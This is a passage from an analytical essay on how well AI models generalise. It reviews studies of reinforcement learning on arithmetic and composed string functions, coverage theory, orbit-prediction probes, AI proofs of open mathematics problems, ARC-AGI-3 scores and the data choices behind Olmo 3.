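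| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

Models trained with rewards for the final answer often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one. The altered problems may also be harder, but that can't explain most of the gap, because the 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for each step solved 73.4% of them.

The two kinds of training look almost the same on the standard problems, which is the kind of case Sutton has in mind. Rewarding each step fixed much of the failure, but it requires someone or something that can judge the steps. The experiment also covers only small models, and it tests whether a model can set aside a habit, which is not quite the same as whether it has seen a problem before.

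### Models trained on known data

Researchers can avoid guessing about the training data by generating all of it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models of 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A program generated arithmetic problems with a chosen number of operations and then put them into words. For example, if a zoo has 2 elephants, three times as many lions, and as many bears as elephants and lions together, finding the number of bears takes two operations. The same calculation can appear as a problem about teachers in a school. A solution counted as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

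They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning after pretraining adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. To separate the two, they gave each model up to 128 attempts at a problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, a measure called pass@128. If it solves the problem on 0.01% of attempts, that chance is 1.3%. If reinforcement learning raises the score for one attempt but not for 128, it has probably made the model more consistent at something it could already do. Pass@128 measures ability only by degree, since any answer with a nonzero probability will turn up eventually given enough attempts.

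Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the share solved in one attempt but never pass@128, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, and it helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

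Difficulty matters so much because they used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. With six attempts per problem, about 47% of problems produce at least one success if each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, but only about 0.06% do if that chance is 0.01%.

A second experiment measured how much prior exposure reinforcement learning needs. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in a new setting, and varied the new setting's share of the data. Half of the later reinforcement-learning problems used the new setting. When it made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills there even after reinforcement learning. At 1%, the model succeeded even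 on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

So a model can learn to solve long problems in a setting where its pretraining contained only the simplest ones. This is real transfer, and the contents of the training data are known. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens of zoo problems. The experiment doesn't establish whether the threshold depends on the share of the data or on the absolute amount. For a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens, 1% would be far more than 100 million tokens.

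The researchers' choices affected the results. For the same amount of computing, further ordinary training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding correct steps also raised the score for one attempt by 4 to 5%. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing problems that a model fails on a single attempt but solves when given many, and updating the selection as the model improves. A program could make this selection without human judgement if it could check the answers.

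### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose pretraining data they did not control. To make sure the model could not have seen their test, they invented names for 25 operations on strings of letters. For example, "func_16" removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aabb" into "ab". The model first learned what each name meant from worked answers with the definitions removed.

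In the next stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers and is then trained to imitate the correct ones.

| Practice in the second stage | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
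| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions therefore carried over to new functions and longer combinations. Accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%. On combinations of five, the advantage over the first-stage model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, we would expect that advantage to shrink with more attempts.

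The errors also changed. On combinations of three functions, the other models ignored part of the combination in more than half of their answers. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never did this, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. It still got only 27% of triples right. If each function succeeded independently 80% of the time, the model would get 64% of pairs and 51% of triples right.

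This is some of the better evidence against Sutton's claim that nothing in the algorithms promotes good generalisation. Both methods trained the same starting model on the same kind of problem, using the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning, which also makes failed attempts less likely, did far better on functions held out of training. However, Yuan and colleagues list only one step size for each method, so unequal tuning may account for part of the difference.

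They also tested transfer to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions raised this to 35%, although the model had never practised Countdown with reinforcement learning. The same training on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no Countdown skills failed completely.

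Longer problems can be harder simply because they are longer, which makes it difficult to tell what such a model has learned. In *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora therefore classify Countdown solutions by the structure of the calculation and follow each structure through training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* repeats the comparison of learning methods using a model with fully known pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off.

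### When skills do not combine

*OMEGA* gave much less encouraging results. Sun and colleagues built 40 generators of mathematical problems and used them for three kinds of test. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems. Compositional problems need two skills that the model practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial is asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

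Transformative problems look like the training problems but need a different idea. In training, the model might count the words it can make from a few letters by listing cases. In the test, it has to count words of length *n* from three letters, each available *n* − 1 times. Listing cases doesn't work for a general *n*. Without the limit on letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

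The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per test. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy for the general-purpose version.

| Test | Change on problems like those in training (points) | Change on new kind of problem (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory, geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Transformative, rank of a matrix | +56 | −30 |

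Training on each skill separately often raised accuracy on that skill above 69%. On compositional problems, which combine two skills, accuracy mostly rose by 6 points or less, and it did not improve at all when the skills were finding common divisors and polynomial roots. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and they shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a related one. On transformative problems, accuracy usually stayed near zero, but for the rank of a matrix it fell from 70% to 40%, so training on the familiar method made the model worse at problems that needed another one.

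Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak compositional results to the lack of combined problems in *OMEGA*'s training. Their model also failed to combine functions after training only on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combining them.

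*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a case that fits less well. The model was trained with reinforcement learning directly on its task, which was to chain three to five calculations in a finite number system. It improved a lot if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two calculations. Without them it did not improve, although it could do each calculation separately.

The two results may be compatible. Llama's training data probably included a lot of computer code with one function inside another, so Yuan and colleagues' model may not have learned the idea of combining functions from scratch. They also began with pairs, while the model in *Select and Improve* was trained on chains of at least three from the start. If it almost never solved one, it would have had almost no successes to learn from, as in Zhang and colleagues' hardest range.

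These failures occurred in small models, and later systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The failures fit Sutton's view, because whether the models combined skills depended on whether someone had included combined problems in training. But nobody had to include every combination, since training on pairs of some functions helped with triples of others.

### Coverage

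Reinforcement learning can only build on answers that the pretrained model sometimes gives. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a theory of why pretraining helps later learning. For a good answer *y* to a question *x*, they compare the probability π(*y*|*x*) under the source of the training data with the probability π̂(*y*|*x*) under the model. The coverage profile is the share of cases in which the model makes the answer at least *N* times too rare:

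$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A low value is good. It means that about *N* attempts will usually be enough to find the answer.

This can differ sharply from the usual measure of pretraining, the average of −log π̂(*y*|*x*). Suppose every question has one right answer. Model A always assigns it a probability of 25%. Model B assigns it a probability of 100% on 95% of questions and one in a billion on the rest.

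| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Right with one attempt | 25% | 95% |
| Right with one of 100 attempts | Over 99.99% | 95% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 5% |

Model B has the lower loss and looks much better at first, but reinforcement learning could improve model A on every question. On the remaining 5% of questions, model B would almost never produce a success to learn from.

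Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a system draws *N* answers and keeps the best. They add that coverage's role in reinforcement learning is less well understood, though some form of it is thought to be necessary there too. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage predicted success over many attempts better than the loss did, and sometimes got worse while the loss was still improving.

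Their main theorem is that training a model to predict the next token improves coverage even though coverage isn't the objective, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss. The loss for a whole answer tends to grow with its length, because errors on individual tokens add up, but the guarantee for coverage doesn't depend on length in this way. For a simplified linear language model, they proved that plain SGD improves coverage less efficiently on long answers, and that rescaling the gradients, loosely as Adam does, removes the problem. So the choice of learning algorithm affects what later training can achieve.

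The theory assumes that the pretraining data already cover the task. Suppose the data source answers correctly 10% of the time, and the model underestimates the probability of only a small share *ε* of the source's answers by a factor of *N*/10. The final error is then about 10*ε*. If the source never answers correctly, the theory gives no guarantee. It therefore explains how a model can learn abilities from its data and make them reliable, but not how it could develop abilities that the data lack.

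### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Knowing all of a model's training data isn't enough to know what the model learned from it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer on simulated orbits of planets around their suns. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The simulations followed Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model relied on anything like those laws.

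Their method, the inductive-bias probe, measures how a trained model extrapolates when it learns something new from a few examples. The board game Othello gives a simple case, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The probe works as follows:

1. Assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the model further on a few sequences of moves and the labels of their boards.
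3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with many different sets of labels.

If the model's predictions are based on the board, two move sequences that reach the same board should get the same prediction, and sequences that reach different boards should often get different ones. The second condition is needed because a model that always predicts 0 would meet the first. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello tended instead to treat boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves.

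For the planets, they trained the model further to predict the force of gravity from a small set of examples. Its predictions were poor. The formula that best described them bore no resemblance to Newton's law, and it changed with the group of solar systems. The model generalised well to new orbits but badly to this related task, apparently because it had learned a collection of rules that were useful for predicting positions and little else.

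In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded the model's data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token with random starting values, so the model began with no information about which positions were close together. It had only partly learned this after training on 20 billion tokens, and a model can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances. A straight-line fit recovered the true coordinates with an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

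In smaller experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15} \, V^{1.33}$$

for *D* training tokens and *V* intervals. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. They replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the model learned to cope with its own small errors.

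They then changed how many past positions the model could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. With a very short history, its internal signals came to represent gravitational forces. Newton's laws need only the last two positions, *r*ₜ and *r*ₜ₋₁, to give the next one. For a short time step Δ*t*,

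$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2 \, GM \, \frac{r_t}{|r_t|^3}$$

where the last term is the pull of the sun. A model that sees little more than these two positions has a good reason to calculate that term.

Both models could predict orbits, and Liu and colleagues controlled which kind of solution each one learned by choosing what input it received, as Yang and colleagues did with recursive models. Liu and colleagues did not build in a law of gravity, but it helped that they knew the right answer was local in time. Someone studying an unknown system would not know in advance whether a short history was enough.

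### How many tests a careful judge would want

The orbit model did well on one kind of new case and badly on another. Boglioni and colleagues measured how often language models' results differ in this way. The task was to judge how two sentences are related, for example whether the first implies the second. They trained two families of models on 128 examples from one collection and tested them on seven others. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on the SNLI collection. Guessing would give 50%.

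| Test collection | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears to generalise much better than OLMo2 if tested only on SciTail, and much worse if tested only on PAWS. One could not tell from OPT's 86.0% on MNLI that it performs at chance level on PAWS.

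Scores on different tests might still rise together because a model gets better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several points in training and predicted its score on every test from its score on the original collection. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one test also did so on another. For some pairs of tests it did, for others it did worse than predicted, and the same pair could give opposite results in different models. The pattern was no more regular in larger models or with a different training collection. The study covers only one task and three training runs per model, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the large differences in the table don't depend on the exact values.

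Boglioni and colleagues recommend several tests but don't say how many. We can estimate the number roughly by assuming that a model fails under a quarter of the conditions that matter and that a judge picks test conditions at random. One test then misses the problem 75% of the time, and seven tests all miss it 13% of the time. At least eleven tests are needed to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. If the model fails under half of the conditions, five are enough.

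Tests that resemble one another provide less evidence, so variety matters more than the number of tests. For a claim about mathematical reasoning, a judge would want tests with new numbers, longer problems, unfamiliar settings, changed rules, new combinations of skills, and problems that need a different method, with at least two tests of most of these. The judge should also choose the tests before seeing any scores, because if a researcher runs twenty tests and reports the best eleven, the result reflects the researcher's selection.

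## Judging success on problems nobody had solved

Altered questions still leave some doubt about what was in a model's training data. If nobody had solved a problem before the model did, the solution can't have been in that data. In 2026, AI systems solved enough open problems in mathematics for such problems to become a practical source of evidence. But the methods may have been in the data, and a model can find a proof without generalising well.

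### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out among the whole numbers. It is a statement about the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis puts every point where the function equals zero on the line with real part 1/2. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about √*x*, ignoring logarithms.

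On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

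*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov about function fields, where a counterpart of the hypothesis was already known. Stepanov's argument counts some zeros several times, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge chose the analogy and the direction, while Claude did much of the technical work. Claude also made at least one decisive choice, setting the length of the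 chain at √*X* for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians the most, and he says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

Their timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related result, to 16 November. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement.

### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

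A linear program looks for the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under limits on labour, materials and so on:

$$\max_x \; c \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b$$

With *d* amounts to choose and *n* limits, the permitted choices form a *d*-dimensional shape with at most *n* flat sides. If there is a best choice and the shape has corners, at least one corner is a best choice. The simplex method, a standard way to find such a corner, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

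In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that *n* − *d* edges are always enough to get from one corner to any other. A cube has *n* = 6 sides and *d* = 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, so it exactly meets the limit. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d* always bounds the number of edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that experts disagreed about the answer and that most would not have bet either way.

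On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof with a Lean certificate. It constructs shapes in which the number of edges grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The number of steps still grows that fast if each step may cross a low-dimensional face instead of following one edge. The smallest such shape has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, so no computer could have found it by testing shapes one at a time, and the model had to find a general argument. Huiberts sees little practical relevance, because real simplex programs use tricks that the conjecture does not cover, including small changes to the limits. She and her colleagues had already shown that versions with such changes run in polynomial time.

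OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Mathematicians already had methods whose running time was polynomial in *n*, *d* and the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial method, the limit on the number of arithmetic steps depends only on *n* and *d*, so replacing a 5 in the data with 5,000,001 doesn't raise it.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds that the same release included a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture. He had put the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to an open online collaboration of mathematicians in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture to another in 2015, but neither group settled its problem. Because the first conjecture was false and the second true, a strategy of always trying to prove conjectures, or always trying to refute them, would have failed on one of the two.

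People supplied the problems, but it isn't clear what else they did. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the instructions or how much its researchers steered the work.

### Recombination, search and generalisation

The Riemann proof clearly recombines known methods. It extends Stepanov's argument, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof includes a census of the published results it uses. In October, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker theorem, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its paper introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A result can recombine known methods and still count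 as generalisation. Yuan and colleagues' model had to combine functions it had learned separately, and most networks they trained in other ways failed to do so.

Some of the success could come from a checker rather than from good generalisation. If a program can reject every wrong proof, a model that generalises poorly will still find a correct one, given enough attempts. Sutton could then apply his exemption for problems with only one solution, since the checker has ruled out every other answer.

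However, Lean checks only whether a step is valid. It accepts a true but useless lemma as readily as the one that solves the problem, so the model still has to choose between approaches. If a proof requires 20 choices, each between ten approaches of which only one works, and mistakes become apparent only at the end, then only one of 10^20 possible sequences of choices leads to the proof.

| Chance of choosing the right approach each time | Expected number of attempts |
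|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | About 1 million |
| 80% | About 87 |

The checker is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the model's tendency to choose some approaches over others. This tendency is a form of the inductive bias discussed in earlier sections. If the model acquired it by training on other problems, then choosing a fruitful approach to a new problem is generalisation in Sutton's sense. It passes his test because the choice could easily have been a bad one.

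The number of attempts therefore matters more than the existence of a checker. The best evidence on that number comes from the results OpenAI released on 6 October. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that allows 10 to 200 attempts, far too few for blind search in the example above. The model must have favoured promising approaches, at least on the problems it solved. The theorem about the zeta function was an exception to the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

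This is strong evidence that trained models do more than retrieve answers or search blindly, but weaker evidence against Sutton's claim about gradient descent. The training data contained a great many proofs, so a new theorem, like a new sketch shown to CLIP, is an unfamiliar example of a familiar kind of material. OpenAI also hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't vary its training algorithm, architecture or data to find out where the preferences came from.

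### Counting the failures

If a company publishes only its successes, nobody can tell how often the model chose badly.

| Results | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 solved |
| OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | 10 solved or substantially advanced |
| OpenAI, 6 October | About 4,000 | 372 solved or partly solved |
| OpenAI, 24 November | Not disclosed | 9 papers |

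OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes the August results as "a selection of ten". OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without getting a result.

In the October release, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000 it had tried. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, and OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

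People had failed on all these problems, so a 6% success rate doesn't indicate poor generalisation. But on the great majority of them, the approaches the model favoured produced nothing useful within the time allowed. A model with the right approach for one problem in sixteen could seem very capable if its owner published only the successes.

First Proof avoids this difficulty because outsiders chose the problems. Eleven mathematicians took ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. None of the problems had appeared online, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI first thought its model had solved six, then withdrew its claim to one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields, where only experts can easily judge whether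 an attempt is right.

Earlier results left open whether AI had solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, as the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. But at least one earlier attempt had failed. Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it produced a new partial result about the zeta function as a by-product.

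### Learning an unfamiliar game

The rules of mathematics are fixed and appear throughout a model's training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, tests whether an AI agent can learn new rules. In earlier versions, a model saw a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and had to solve another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games with several levels, and the agent gets neither the rules nor the goal. It has to press buttons, see what changes and work out how to win.

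For each completed level, the benchmark calculates the agent's score by dividing a human player's number of moves by the agent's and squaring the result, with a cap on the credit for being faster. If the person needed 10 moves and the agent 20, the agent gets 25% for that level. To get a high score, an agent therefore has to learn about as quickly as a person and can't just try every button for hours.

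| System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO agent system | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| Tufa Labs' program | 2026 competition | 72.56% |

The newest scores, for GPT-6.2 Astra and the competition winner, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The setup, or harness, is the software around the model that determines what it sees and remembers. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's higher score, which came with a different harness called the Provider Adapter. NVIDIA (2026) attributes the rise from 30% to 100% to the design of its whole agent system.

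OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that suggests why the setup matters so much. The settings let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning instead of losing it after every move, and compress older material when it ran out of room. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

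Someone had to choose those settings, as Sutton would expect. But memory is useful in any game and contains no hints about the rules of a particular one, so the trained model must already have been able to work out these games. This is less clear for a whole agent system, which can include its designers' ideas about how to explore.

These scores also don't measure how new the games were to the models. Companies have known since March what kind of game to expect, and could train models on similar ones even if the test games are secret. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, the best competition score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Some of that rise probably came from people learning what works on this type of puzzle.

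### Models with an old cut-off date

Researchers can control what counts as new by training a model only on text from before a certain date and testing it on later discoveries. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues did the training step with Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The text for the earliest version stops at 1913.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a particularly hard test of this kind (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

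Many of the ingredients existed by 1911, including special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted, so theorists had a number to check their work against. But these ingredients also led to a rival to Einstein's theory, which Gunnar Nordström developed in 1912 and 1913. It was compatible with special relativity and agreed with Newton for weak gravity, but it was wrong about Mercury and about how much gravity bends starlight. A model that ranked Einstein's theory above Nordström's before anyone had measured the bending would pass Sutton's test more convincingly than one that finds the only answer a checker will accept.

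Later knowledge could easily leak into the test. A book listed as published in 1900 may have a modern preface or may have been published later. A physicist who asks for a theory based on curved spacetime gives away the central idea. If the model produces a thousand theories and someone who knows the answer picks out the right one, the model hasn't shown that it could pick it out itself. The testers would have to fix the instructions in advance and count every attempt. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on.

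### Work that no program can check

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. That difference would explain why mathematics has advanced so quickly, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's attempts, and a program can score a proof much more reliably than a building design. The essay appeared ten days before the Riemann proof, but the proof is consistent with its claim because proofs can be checked.

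The Remote Labor Index is a useful test of their claim. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Agents attempt real freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and animation, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

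The contrast between GPT-6 Astra's two scores supports the idea of a gap. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because theorems and animations share no common scale, and a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is substantial. Some failures may also come from trouble with video or design software and have little to do with generalisation.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. He expected another student, who does well after only 100 hours, to have the better career. He thought models' resemblance to the first student might explain why they did so well on benchmarks but disappointed people in practice. Shortly afterwards, he clarified that larger models would keep improving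 but would still lack something important.

A model could solve problems that defeat every mathematician and still learn much less than they do from each page it reads. A mathematician who reads 50 pages a day for 40 years reads 730,000 pages, or about 365 million tokens at 500 tokens a page. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read about 27,000 times as much.

Other evidence has since weakened his case. When he spoke, the best agent failed on 97.5% of the freelance projects, and the best now fails on 58.7%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also show that models learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, though after far more training. But people don't start from nothing either, since evolution shaped their brains and they have years of experience before they see a puzzle game. Anyone comparing the two fairly would have to decide how much of that to count as training.

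## Tracing the choices researchers make

Before a language model's final training run, its developers train trial versions, compare them and keep what works. This is the closest thing the model has to evolution. Sutton credits this process with good generalisation.

Development therefore has two loops. In the inner loop, gradient descent finds weights *w*(*c*) for a given configuration *c*, meaning a choice of problem, data, architecture and settings. In the outer loop, researchers compare the configurations in some set *C* and keep the one that scores best on held-out cases:

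$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \text{accuracy}_{\text{held-out}}\big(w(c)\big)$$

Only the outer loop uses cases outside the training data, so it selects for generalisation directly. Kaiming initialisation, CLIP's varied web images and well-tuned optimiser settings all came out of loops like this. To judge how much the outer loop contributes to generalisation, we need to know what was chosen, how much each choice helped, and who or what made it.

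### The choices behind one open model

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Choice | How the team made it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | By hand | Mostly the same as Olmo 2, but three in four layers look back at most 4,096 tokens |
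| Filters for web pages | By hand | Rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion |
| Development tests | By a clustering program, then by hand | 43 tasks, grouped by skill |
| How often to repeat good web pages | By formula | Up to seven copies |
| Mix of topics and sources | By automated search | Many small trial models |
| Maths data for the second stage | By hand, after trial runs | 25 sources tested in 80 runs, five kept |
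| Step size for fine-tuning | By a search over four values | Four runs in parallel |

The formula for repeating web pages gives more copies to pages that a quality classifier ranks higher. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the training mix needs 150 billion. If the formula drops the worst 40% and repeats the best 5% seven times, the best pages supply 35 billion tokens. The remaining 55% must supply 115 billion, or about 2.1 copies each on average. Researchers set the limit of seven copies after running experiments.

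To choose the mix, a program trained models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix. It then fitted a formula that predicts the score on each task from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the chosen mix beat the natural proportions by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts correct answers. The chosen mix did worse on 13 of 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035.

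When Ettinger and colleagues used development tests that emphasised maths, coding or question answering, the program produced mixes that favoured the corresponding skill. So the program set the proportions in each mix, but people determined which skill the mix would favour by choosing the tests.

The team shaped the maths data more directly. They trained a model on problems modelled on a benchmark, which is a deliberate form of domain contamination. For each of 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark, they generated 100 similar ones, with solutions and discussions. Continuing to train the model on an equal mix of this material and web text raised its score by 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 on GSM8K, a different maths benchmark.

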